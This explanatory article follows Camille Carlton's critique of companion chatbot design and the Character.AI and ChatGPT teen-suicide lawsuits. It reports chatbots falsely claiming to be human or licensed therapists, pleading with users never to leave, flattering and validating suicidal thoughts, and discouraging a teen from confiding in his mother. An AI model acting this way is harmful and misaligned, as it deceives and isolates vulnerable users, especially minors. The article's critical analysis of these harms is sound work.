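# Camille Carlton on how the design of companion chatbots harms users, especially minors

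## Camille Carlton and the origin of the "race to intimacy" idea, 2023

Camille Carlton works on technology policy at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit concerned with how technology's design affects people and society. She argues that chatbots that act as friends, partners or confidants harm users, especially minors, because of how companies design them, and that the known cases are more than rare misuse. In *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*, Carlton (2025) blamed the way the entire industry designs and releases chatbots, rather than any single product.

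Carlton was policy director at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) when she made this argument in 2024 and 2025. CHT's profile of her, *Camille Carlton*, now lists her as Senior Director of Strategy and Impact, still in charge of policy strategy. She holds a master's degree in development from the London School of Economics. Before joining CHT, she was at UC Berkeley, where she researched the power of online platforms and how to hold them accountable, according to Seton Hall Law's speaker biography, *Camille Carlton*.

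Carlton is both a commentator on chatbots and an expert for families suing their makers. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people converse with invented characters, and in 2025 the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both families had lost a teenage son to suicide, and Carlton has written that she served as a technical expert on both cases. According to the *Litigation Case Study* from Center for Humane Technology (CHT), the organization taught Garcia's lawyers how the product works, researched its design and psychological risks, helped shape the arguments that reached the press, and took the case to policymakers. Carlton's accounts of how these products work draw on close study, and they also support a legal claim of design defect, meaning a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Results from chatbot tests run only by CHT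 or the plaintiffs' lawyers therefore need a second source.

### How a companion chatbot works

A companion chatbot is one built or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. Examples include Character.AI and Replika, an older app that offers an artificial friend. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, but some people also use it for company or emotional support.

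Both kinds run on a large language model, which a company trains on a vast quantity of writing by having it predict missing or following words. The trained model can continue almost any text in keeping with what came before. The app creates the persona by sending the model a single text that contains a description of the character, as much of the conversation as the app has stored, and the user's new message. The description gives the character a name, a temperament, a manner of speaking and perhaps a relationship to the user. The model generates the character's next lines, and the app displays them as a reply. The app repeats this process at each turn with a slightly longer text. The model need not change between turns, and the character seems to remember the user because the app sends the stored text again each time.

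In the Center for Humane Technology's 2024 podcast episode *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, Carlton explained that Character.AI's users can give a character an image, a name and some general instructions, but every character on the app runs on the same model, which the company trained.

Users' expectations also shape the chatbot's persona. In *Echo Chambers of One*, another Center for Humane Technology podcast episode, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which three groups talked with the same chatbot. The researchers told one group that it had empathy, another that it was manipulative and was trying to sell a subscription, and the third that it was only computer code. The groups wrote to it differently and got different replies, which tended to reinforce their initial beliefs. This gives Carlton some support, since Character.AI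 has set this kind of expectation by advertising its characters as "AI that feels alive". It also means that part of the persona comes from users rather than designers.

CHT criticizes three design practices. Engagement optimization means designing a product so that people use it longer and more often. Anthropomorphic design makes software seem human through features such as claimed feelings, an invented daily life or a natural voice. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter, agree with and validate users regardless of the truth or their interests. CHT fears that together these practices produce emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot for comfort or company that is hard to give up or that displaces other people.

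### The race for attention

The idea of a race to intimacy grew out of CHT's earlier account of social media. A platform that sells advertising earns more the longer people look at it. A firm that declined to use a feature that kept people scrolling would lose them to a rival that used it, so each firm adopted whatever held users longest, including endless feeds with no natural stopping points and recommendations that favored outrage. CHT calls the market in which online businesses compete this way the attention economy. Aza Raskin, a co-founder of CHT, helped create it. He is best known for inventing the "infinite scroll", as Utopias with Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan's *Can We Still Make Humane Technology?* notes.

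On this account, the harm can arise without anyone intending it. Tristan Harris, the other co-founder to speak for CHT on the subject, describes engineers who were only trying to maximize engagement and did not foresee where the recommendations would lead. No single firm can end such a race, because the others would continue. Raskin concludes that treating addiction, disinformation and mental health as separate problems is a game of whack-a-mole, since the competition keeps producing all of them.

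### "The A.I. Dilemma"

Harris and Raskin applied this account to chatbots in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) dates the talk to March 9, 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4. CHT released its own recording on March 24 as a podcast episode, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), and said it had presented the material to heads of institutions and media organizations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris and Raskin discussed the race to intimacy in two short passages. Most of the talk dealt with other subjects, including voice cloning, the speed of technical progress and the risk of human extinction.

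In the talk, Harris and Raskin called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software chose what each person saw. They described language models, which write the material themselves, as the second. Harris said that where engagement is the business model, companies go from competing for attention to competing for "an intimate spot in your life", and he gave Replika as an example. Raskin called this the "race to intimacy" and said the winner would be whichever chatbot holds the "primary intimate relationship in your life".

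Raskin tied this to a thought experiment called AlphaPersuade, named after AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go partly by playing against itself. Two AI systems each receive a secret topic, and each scores by getting the other to speak well of that topic. Raskin argued that after enough rounds the winner would be more persuasive than any human, and that companies would use it in the race to intimacy. He thought such a system was feasible with the technology of the day but did not point to anyone who had built one. The argument does not depend on such a system, since a company needs only to find out which replies bring people back.

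These were all predictions, and the talk included bolder ones. Raskin also said that 2024 would be the last human election, meaning that whoever had more computing power would win from then on. Boing Boing was sympathetic but advised readers to treat the talk with some skepticism.

The speakers cited Snapchat, the messaging app popular with teenagers, as present-day evidence. About a week earlier, it had added My AI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT, and pinned it to the top of users' friend lists. Harris pointed out that My AI keeps answering after ten in the evening, when friends have stopped. Raskin had tested it that same day, posing as a 13-year-old who had met someone 18 years older on Snapchat and was about to leave on a surprise out-of-state trip with that person. The replies were cheerful and congratulatory. When the messages turned to sex, the chatbot recommended waiting until ready but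 kept giving advice. None of the replies Raskin read out questioned the adult's age or suggested telling a parent.

The test was a single conversation that a critic of the industry conducted and chose to present, so it can show that the failure was possible but not how often it happened. It exposed a lack of effective age safeguards, meaning the age ratings, age checks and restrictions that keep minors away from unsuitable products or features, and it fits the charge that companies released chatbots in haste. It is weak evidence that companies were competing for intimacy. The evidence for that is where Snapchat placed My AI and Harris's reading of the motive, which was that Snapchat would otherwise lose to companies that did the same. Later in the talk, Raskin overstated the result when he spoke as if the chatbot had been "persuaded into grooming a child". In his test, the invented adult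 did the grooming, and My AI failed to recognize it.

### How far the comparison with social media holds

Chatbot companies also compete for users and benefit from the time they spend. Several well-funded companies sell similar chatbots, and a dissatisfied user can open another within a minute. Harris argued in the 2024 Center for Humane Technology podcast that a company that has raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation must justify that figure quickly, so it will want as many users as possible for as long as possible, and that flattery is one obvious way to keep them. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project and one of Garcia's lead lawyers, said that young users' private thoughts and feelings are also valuable as training data, because companies find such data very hard to get.

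Companion chatbots, however, lack a check that social media has. Posts on a social network have an audience, so a friend or parent may notice that something is wrong, but a conversation with a companion chatbot is private and one-to-one. Jain noted that even a user who creates a character and makes it public cannot see what it says to others, although the company can. Pattie Maes, who works with Pataranutaporn at MIT, expects "bubbles of one" to follow, in which a person and an agreeable chatbot drift away from everyone else's view of things.

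Companion chatbots also differ from social networks in authorship. A social network ranks what other people have written and can disclaim responsibility for their words, but a companion chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Harris compared Character.AI's talk of user-created characters to a social network's defense that it merely hosts user content, and found the defense weaker for Character.AI because the company, not its users, trained the model. The analogy understates CHT's case on this point, because a model can write a reply for one person at one moment, while a feed can only select from existing content.

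The comparison is weakest on money. An advertising business sells more advertisements the longer people stay, and showing one more post costs it next to nothing. A chatbot company that lives on subscriptions collects the same monthly fee whether someone chats for ten minutes a day or four hours, and it pays for the computing behind every reply. These costs are considerable. Garcia's suit alleges that Google contributed at least tens of millions of dollars' worth of cloud computing and processors to Character.AI. The heaviest users may well be the least profitable, and a company that looked only at this month's margin would want them to chat less.

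A subscription rewards something close to what Raskin described. People rarely cancel a companion they would miss, so the company gains from their attachment even when it gains nothing from extra minutes of use. His version of the race, in which the closest relationship wins, arguably fits this business better than a simple contest for time. Growth can also matter more than profit margin for a young company funded by investors, which is the situation Harris had in mind. But Harris was inferring a motive from incentives by imagining himself in the company's place, which makes the motive plausible but doesn't prove it.

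It is also unclear whether anyone "wins" in Raskin's sense. Harris observed that a teenager without a Snapchat or Instagram account is shut out of social life, and this ties users to the networks where their friends are. Leaving a companion chatbot does not cut users off from their friends. The stored history and familiar persona give them a reason to stay, which may be strong for some people and slight for many others, who can use several chatbots side by side.

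### From attention to attachment

The Center for Humane Technology's January 2026 newsletter *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* argues that a market it calls the "attachment economy" is emerging as the successor to the attention economy. This market turns people's capacity to form bonds into a commodity, according to the newsletter. The argument comes from Zak Stein, a researcher who founded the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition.

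Attachment is used here in the psychological sense, meaning the system through which infants bond with their caregivers and which shapes later relationships. Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* reports Stein's view that products that capture attention affect where people look and for how long, while products that capture attachment affect whom people turn to for comfort and approval, and through that their sense of who they are. Stein compares the first to substance abuse and the second to a bad relationship, so a person who gives up a chatbot may need to grieve as well as break a habit. Hours of use are therefore a less important sign of harm than whether someone has come to prefer the chatbot to friends, partners or parents. Stein calls this a subclinical attachment disorder because it falls short of a diagnosis.

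Stein answers the objection that children have always had imaginary companions by arguing that a teddy bear never tries to convince a child that it is real. The bear helps the child learn to do without a parent for a while, and a healthy child still prefers the parent. A therapist who commented on the post thought this missed the point. The therapist wrote that the bear is harmless because the child has people around, while the demand for companion chatbots comes from those who already lack such people, which makes the chatbots a "symptom and accelerant" of loneliness more than its cause. If that is right, better design would reduce the harm but leave much of the demand in place.

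Stein's account is a hypothesis, and he labels its most specific claim as one. He proposes that spending long hours reading emotions into a chatbot that has none can disturb how the brain checks social reality, and can bring on psychosis-like states in people who have never had them. He attributes this to mirror neurons, which respond both when an individual acts and when it watches another act, but neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells contribute to understanding other people. He has dozens of cases, with transcripts and interviews, and is gathering more with researchers at the University of North Carolina. Because these cases came to light through harm, they can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, or to determine what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) nonetheless writes of millions who are quietly becoming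 dependent. Maes, who took part in research on this question with OpenAI, told CHT's podcast that people who talk to ChatGPT almost as a lover or closest friend account for a very small percentage of its use. By Carlton's count, ChatGPT has more than 100 million daily users, so even a very small percentage could be a large number of people.

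## Carlton's argument about Character.AI, from 2024

The race to intimacy was still a prediction in 2023, and the lawsuit against Character.AI gave CHT its first detailed case. Jain said that debate about AI had until then been mostly hypothetical, and that campaigners had been waiting for a concrete example of harm, which they expected to involve a child.

Megan Garcia filed the suit on October 22, 2024, according to the docket listing in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2024). (The Center for Humane Technology case study mistakenly gives November.) She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, the founders' former employer. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) sets out her allegations. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when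 he was 14. He talked mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, became dependent on them within months and withdrew from other activities. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia alleged that the app's design caused his death. Jain accepted that other things in his life may have contributed.

### From incentive to harm

Carlton made her argument about Character.AI on the November 2024 Center for Humane Technology podcast, alongside Harris and Jain, and in an explainer for parents. According to Carlton, in *What Are AI Companion Chatbots?*, chatbot companies have moved away from advertising and now use conversations as data to improve their models. Longer conversations provide more data, so the company builds features that keep people talking. Users then stay longer, confide more and treat the character as a person. Some become emotionally dependent, and a user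 who turns to the character in a crisis is relying on a product with few safeguards.

Carlton's clearest example of such a feature is a character apologizing for a slow reply and explaining that it had been eating dinner. The excuse serves only to suggest a person with a life elsewhere, and Carlton called it "fully unnecessary". She attributed both the excuse and the use of fillers such as "um" to the way the company trained the model. According to Garcia's complaint, the app also showed an ellipsis beside the character's name, as if someone were typing.

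Carlton said that the company used these features intentionally to keep Sewell online. The chatbot's excuse about dinner does not prove intent, because a model trained on human conversation will produce such excuses whether or not anyone at the company wanted it to. Internal records or training instructions could settle the question. But Carlton's case against the product can succeed without proof of intent, because strict product liability does not require that a manufacturer even knew of a defect. It is enough that the company could have discouraged claims like the one about dinner in training and released the model without doing so.

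Some characters even claimed to be real people. Jain described therapist characters that insisted they were licensed professionals, despite an on-screen notice that everything they said was made up. The lawyers' testers sometimes wondered whether a human had taken over. Carlton added that many app store reviews came from people who believed they were talking to a human. The reviews show that some users were confused, but reviewers are a poor sample for judging how common this was.

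Carlton also described voice calls, which Character.AI added later. Users could speak with a character in real time and, if it was based on a celebrity, hear an imitation of that person's voice. The calls strengthen her general argument but do not help explain what happened to Garcia's son.

Carlton was more struck by small expressions of attachment that the chatbot repeated over months, such as pleas never to leave and hopes that the user would not fall in love with anyone in the real world. She said the user might look back and not know how things had reached that point. Such a gradual change is likely because the app sends the model the stored conversation, which includes earlier affectionate messages. Carlton thought young users were especially susceptible because their brains are still developing. Harris compared the pleas to the way cults cut members off from outsiders. He also spoke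 of the AI discovering such strategies on its own, but nobody on the podcast offered evidence for that. Possessive lovers are common in fiction, so a model that imitates fiction will imitate them too.

Carlton's explainer says that the app set few or no time limits, so users could chat for hours. Jain said that in the exchanges available to the lawyers, no notice directed Sewell to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The character sometimes discouraged him from suicide and at other times brought it up again.

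Carlton writes in her explainer that the company used conversations for further training. On the podcast she raised "big questions" about whether this broke privacy law, given that the company had marketed the app to users as young as 12. She cited the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which covers children under 13. It could protect a 12-year-old user but would not have covered Garcia's son.

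According to the complaint, the app was rated for ages 12 and up before August 2024. By the time of the podcast, it was rated 17 and up. Carlton thought the company was probably reacting to bad press. Jain suggested a link to a deal with Google that August, but called this conjecture. The earlier rating supports Carlton's claim that these harms are more than misuse, because a 14-year-old who talked for hours with a fictional character was within the advertised age range and using the product as the company offered it.

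### Who makes the characters

Carlton argued that Character.AI's training of the shared model affects how characters behave much more than the short descriptions users write for them. In CHT's tests, she said, characters kept producing replies that did not fit their descriptions. Users create most of the characters on the app, so the company could say that other people wrote them. She suspected it of calling users "developers" to avoid responsibility in advance.

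Section 230, a US law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Carlton argued that the law is less relevant to text generated by a company's own model.

Jain said that in several rounds of testing, the lawyers created characters with explicit instructions not to kiss or engage in any sexual activity, and that the characters did so anyway within minutes. Jain did not cite a published record or say how many characters the lawyers created, how many broke the instruction or what the testers wrote to them. The testers' messages matter most. If the testers flirted, the result shows that a written instruction does little to stop a persistent user. If they did not, the model itself was turning ordinary conversations sexual, which is a worse fault.

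Even taken at face value, the test addresses only part of the company's reply. Users also shape the chatbot's responses, as Pataranutaporn's experiment suggested, so a teenager who writes romantic scenes is partly shaping what the chatbot writes back. Character.AI also lets users create personas for themselves, though according to the complaint, it was unclear how strongly these affect the characters. The user's influence is still a weak excuse for sexual responses to a minor, because the company could see the conversations, controlled the model and decided who could open an account.

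### Motive, training material and foresight

Carlton's account of the company's motive is less well supported than her account of its design. Character.AI is free to use, but it sold a $9.99 monthly subscription with faster replies and exclusive content. Sewell paid for it. Harris said on the same podcast that having paying customers might make the company easier to hold liable than a free social network. The Center for Humane Technology case study gives another motive, the race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks.

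The company's finances offer some support for Carlton's emphasis on data. Character.AI had no revenue when it reached its billion-dollar valuation in March 2023, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In August 2024 it announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model. These sums had little to do with subscriptions. But Google also rehired the founders and other key staff, and nobody has shown how much of the price reflected users' conversations. The rest of Carlton's argument does not depend on how valuable those conversations were, because companies also make money from attached users through subscriptions.

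Carlton also said that Character.AI's model had probably learned from illegal material. She cited research by the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had found images of child sexual abuse in public datasets used to train AI. That research examined captioned images used to train image generators, whereas Character.AI's characters converse in text. When Harris asked what data had produced the sexual replies, Jain answered, "We don't know." Carlton linked the public datasets to Character.AI by citing the company's incentives and common industry practice, which is too little evidence for so serious a charge. Her argument does not need the charge, since a model can learn sexual role-play from lawful fiction.

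Carlton said that both founders had co-written a Google paper on the dangers of anthropomorphic design, which she took as evidence that they had foreseen the harm. She did not name the paper but probably meant the 2022 one on LaMDA, the conversational model the two had worked on at Google. That paper warns that people may attribute a personality to such a system, and that someone could exploit this to deceive or manipulate them. But the warning is a short passage in a paper about building a better chatbot, and it concerns deception more than dependence. It shows that the founders' team knew people would treat the software as human, but not that the founders expected teenagers to become attached to it.

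The complaint contains stronger evidence of foresight. It alleges that Google refused the founders' request to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. The founders then left and started Character.AI. If this is accurate, they knew Google had considered similar technology too risky to release, and went ahead with their own version.

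### The defense and the ruling

The company said it cared deeply about its users' safety, and its lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, the Free Speech Center reported. Its main legal defense was the First Amendment. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company argued that the suit targeted expressive content and that courts had regularly dismissed similar negligence and product liability claims against media and technology companies. The defendants compared the characters to those in video games, which have constitutional protection. They also argued that product liability law did not apply because Character.AI was a service.

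Judge Anne Conway ruled on their motions to dismiss on May 21, 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would offer a remedy. Conway allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment to proceed. She kept Google in the case on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly helped the company distribute it. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

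Conway held that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the characters' output was speech. The plaintiff's side has overstated the ruling. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* says she concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, though she left that question open. She kept the founders as defendants only to give Garcia time to gather evidence on whether the Florida court had authority over them, and she allowed them to object again later, but the CHT case study says that she "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping them in the case.

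Conway's ruling on product status bears most directly on Carlton's argument. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design complaints, several of which match Carlton's list, were the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

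The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also regards design choices as part of a developer's expression. Carlton's example of the invented dinner is hard to classify. It is a human mannerism, which Conway would count as design, but it is also a sentence in a story, which a novelist could write without legal risk. A missing age check or an ellipsis that imitates typing is much easier to separate from what the characters say. Carlton's argument is therefore legally stronger for these features than for the characters' words, although she finds the words more harmful.

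FIRE, a free-speech group, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory in its piece *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Goldman expected several points to look different at summary judgment, the later stage when a judge examines evidence. For example, Google could then show what it or Character.AI had done about the safety concerns from 2021.

On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had settled, and the court closed the case. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective or whether a defect caused Sewell's death. A later *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, about a dispute over lawyers' fees, records the settlement but not its terms. The 2025 ruling establishes only that such a claim can get past a motion to dismiss in one federal court applying Florida law. Before that ruling, Carlton had warned that product liability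 law varies by state and that the same facts might lead to a different outcome elsewhere.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had entered bankruptcy to seek a court-supervised sale and would wind down the platform if no workable bid emerged. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

### Limits for users under 18

Character.AI announced its largest change for minors on October 29, 2025, while the suit was still pending. It said it would end open-ended chats with characters for users under 18, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The change took effect on November 25, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of users affected at about 2 million, roughly 10% of the app's 20 million users.

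The company's explanation came close to Carlton's view. The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A worry that remains when every filter works is more about the relationship with the character than about any particular message. But the company attributed the question to others and did not say that its product had harmed anyone.

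Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, feared that the cutoff itself could put some young users at risk of self-harm, and asked California to issue a public warning. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* also included the company's reply that it had consulted experts in teen safety, limited daily hours before the cutoff and given users lists of mental health resources. Halpern's fear makes sense only if some teenagers had come to depend on the characters, as Carlton claimed, but it was only a prediction.

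The limit also depends on knowing who is under 18. While the company was preparing the change, Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, noted that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one.

Jain had called for a moratorium on such chatbots for children a year earlier, and Character.AI's new rule came close to imposing one on its own app. Garcia told NBC News that the rule came "too late". Adults could still have open-ended chats, although Carlton's objections to chatbots that invent lives for themselves and plead with users never to leave apply to users of any age.

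## The argument extended to ChatGPT, and Carlton's proposed remedies, from 2025

The second lawsuit Carlton worked on suggested that the problem she had described at Character.AI, which sold its characters as companions, was not confined to companion apps. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26, his family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

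Two weeks later, Carlton wrote that the crucial difference from Garcia's case was the product. OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a tool for getting things done, but people inevitably also bring it their worries about health and relationships, and she argued that its design encourages them to. In her view, a company must make its product safe for the ways people actually use it, however it markets the product. She also warned that schools and employers could build the same model into classroom software or wellness programs without testing it for those purposes.

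JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology and science commission, supports her on this point, finding no meaningful policy distinction between chatbots marketed as companions and chatbots that people use that way. It cites a 2025 UK survey of teenagers who used AI companions, in which ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%.

Center for Humane Technology's *Key Takeaways* (2025) calls general-purpose chatbots "equally capable" of causing psychological harm, which is more than the evidence supports. JCOTS cites a study in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. ChatGPT may still be involved in more cases because far more people use it.

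### Four design features

Carlton and CHT blame four features of ChatGPT as it worked when Adam used it. One is the follow-up question or offer at the end of an answer, which gives the user something to respond to. A company can encourage this in training or in the standing instructions it sends to the model. Carlton wrote that ChatGPT extended conversations this way when it could have answered a homework question and stopped. CHT says it kept asking Adam questions when the subject was his distress.

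Follow-up questions are useful in schoolwork, because a good tutor asks which step the student did not follow. JCOTS notes that they can also lead people to information they would not have looked for. Even in a conversation about suicide, asking a question is not wrong in itself, since a counselor would ask one too, but to judge the danger and bring in other people.

The language of friendship is a form of anthropomorphic design. ChatGPT writes in the first person, and training can make it sound warm and concerned. According to Carlton, it presented itself as Adam's trusted "friend" and eventually deterred him from confiding in his mother. A friendly tone also has benefits, since people may ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a person. Carlton's objection covers several things that a designer could separate. Saying "I can't open that file" doesn't mislead anyone, but claiming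 to know and care about the user is misleading. Advice to keep something from a parent is dangerous in any tone.

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes or passages from earlier chats and sends them to the model again in later ones, as companion apps do with a character's history. This spares people from explaining their job or their allergies every time. Carlton alleged that ChatGPT stored Adam's most painful disclosures and used them to prolong later conversations. But without memory, a chatbot would not know that a user had been in danger the day before. CHT also wants companies to use memory to recognize when someone is in crisis, so it objects to what OpenAI did with the stored details rather than to memory itself.

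The last feature is validation. Carlton described ChatGPT as "always encouraging, always validating", and CHT says this affirmed Adam's suicidal thoughts. Encouragement helps a student who is about to give up on geometry, but a model that has learned to affirm whatever users say will also affirm their despair.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A company can train a chatbot to flatter users without intending to. After a model has learned to continue text, the company has it write several answers to the same request, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second program learns to predict these preferences and scores new answers. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers more often. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, those answers score higher, and the chatbot becomes more agreeable.

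OpenAI described a case of this in May 2025, after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update, released in late April, had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said its changes together had weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

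This supports Carlton's claim that sycophancy comes from how companies build chatbots more strongly than it supports her account of the motive. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, not that they stayed longer or came back. Approval and engagement may often go together, but a company can produce a flattering chatbot simply by trying to please its users.

Adam died on April 11, about two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update also cannot explain what happened to him. CHT's summary mentions the withdrawal directly after its list of features, which makes the connection look closer than it is. The earlier version may well have been sycophantic too, since OpenAI had also trained it on people's preferences, but the evidence for that has to come from Adam's conversations.

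CHT links the features to competition. It says that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of a Google release and cut safety testing to a week. It also says that OpenAI executives talked of getting the "data flywheel" going, in which more use brings more data and so a better product. If internal records confirm this, they will be better evidence of a race than Harris's inference from incentives, although they would show a race for users and data, and only indirectly a race for intimacy.

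### The complaint's figures and OpenAI's answer

According to CHT, Adam's use rose from occasional homework help to four hours a day by March 2025. The complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025), along with 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems flagged for self-harm. CHT says the rate of flags rose tenfold in four months.

In its summary, CHT stresses that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. This is the least informative of the figures. Chatbots usually write much longer messages than their users, and a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline counts as a mention. The flags matter more, because they suggest that part of OpenAI's system detected the danger while another part continued the conversation.

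OpenAI answered the complaint on November 25, 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said the full chat history shows it was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that Adam also told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. If so, ChatGPT did not cut him off as completely as CHT's account implies.

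The referrals also contradict the claim in Carlton's article that ChatGPT does not redirect the conversation when a user expresses distress. By Fortune's account of the complaint, it sometimes offered crisis resources and often did not. But a hundred referrals are not a full defense, because they show that the chatbot repeatedly detected a risk, and the family's complaint is about how it responded at other times.

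OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It pointed out that its terms of use prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. This contradicts Carlton's thesis that the harm comes from design. In product liability law, misuse is usually a weaker defense when the manufacturer could have foreseen it. OpenAI had built a system to flag messages about self-harm, and on the day the family sued, it published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". Both will make it hard for OpenAI to show that it did not expect people in crisis to use ChatGPT.

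OpenAI has a stronger argument on causation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it hard to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT, though they do not clear the company, since a product can worsen an existing danger. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI stressed that such evidence is private, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The public has therefore seen only the passages each side chose to quote.

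On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026) said it expected its newest suits to join the group. By early December 2026, no court had decided whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused Adam's death.

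Many lawsuits besides the Raine case now cite features on Carlton's list. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be grouped, Jain among them, blamed memory, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, prolonged conversation and round-the-clock availability. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company works to build dependency. This repetition adds less support than it would if the suits were independent, because Jain's organization worked on many of the private cases, and the eight states share outside lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages.

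### The comparison with copyright

Carlton argued that the technology to prevent such deaths already exists. ChatGPT shuts down a conversation when someone asks for copyrighted material, she said, so OpenAI could have it do the same when a user is in danger. The Raine complaint makes the same comparison.

The comparison shows that OpenAI can stop its chatbot from answering and has chosen to refuse firmly on some subjects, but it does not show that distress is as easy to recognize as those subjects. A request for the full text of a recent novel is usually clear from a single message. Distress may emerge over weeks through remarks that each look harmless, and a student writing about *Hamlet* can use similar words.

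Tests of chatbots show the same difference. In research that Fortune (2025) described on the day of the lawsuit, three chatbots regularly refused to answer the most dangerous questions about suicide, but their answers varied when the questions were slightly less direct. Chatbots could therefore already refuse firmly on self-harm, as Carlton said, but they did so most reliably when the danger was obvious.

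Mistakes can also do more harm here than in copyright cases. Someone wrongly refused a song lyric loses very little, but someone in despair may feel rejected at the worst moment if the chatbot abruptly ends the conversation. The copyright response is therefore a poor model for what should happen next. Carlton's other proposal, directing the person to human help, is better.

The 377 flags support Carlton's argument better than the comparison does, because they suggest that OpenAI already had a way to detect the danger in Adam's messages. But according to the complaint, 181 of the flags scored above 50% confidence and only 23 above 90%. OpenAI would still have had to decide how confident the system must be before it acts, and a low threshold would interrupt many people who are in no danger. A count of flags that keeps rising for months is a much safer basis for action than any single message.

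OpenAI also disclosed in its August post that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training weaken. This qualifies Carlton's claim that the solution already exists, because a model that responds well to a first mention of suicide may respond badly after hundreds of messages. It also strengthens her case against features that prolong conversations, since they can keep users talking past the point where the safeguards work well.

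### Carlton's remedies and OpenAI's changes

Carlton proposed that companies turn off humanlike features by default, limit how much people use the chatbot, and direct users to human support when they need it. She also called on lawmakers, regulators and courts to hold companies accountable.

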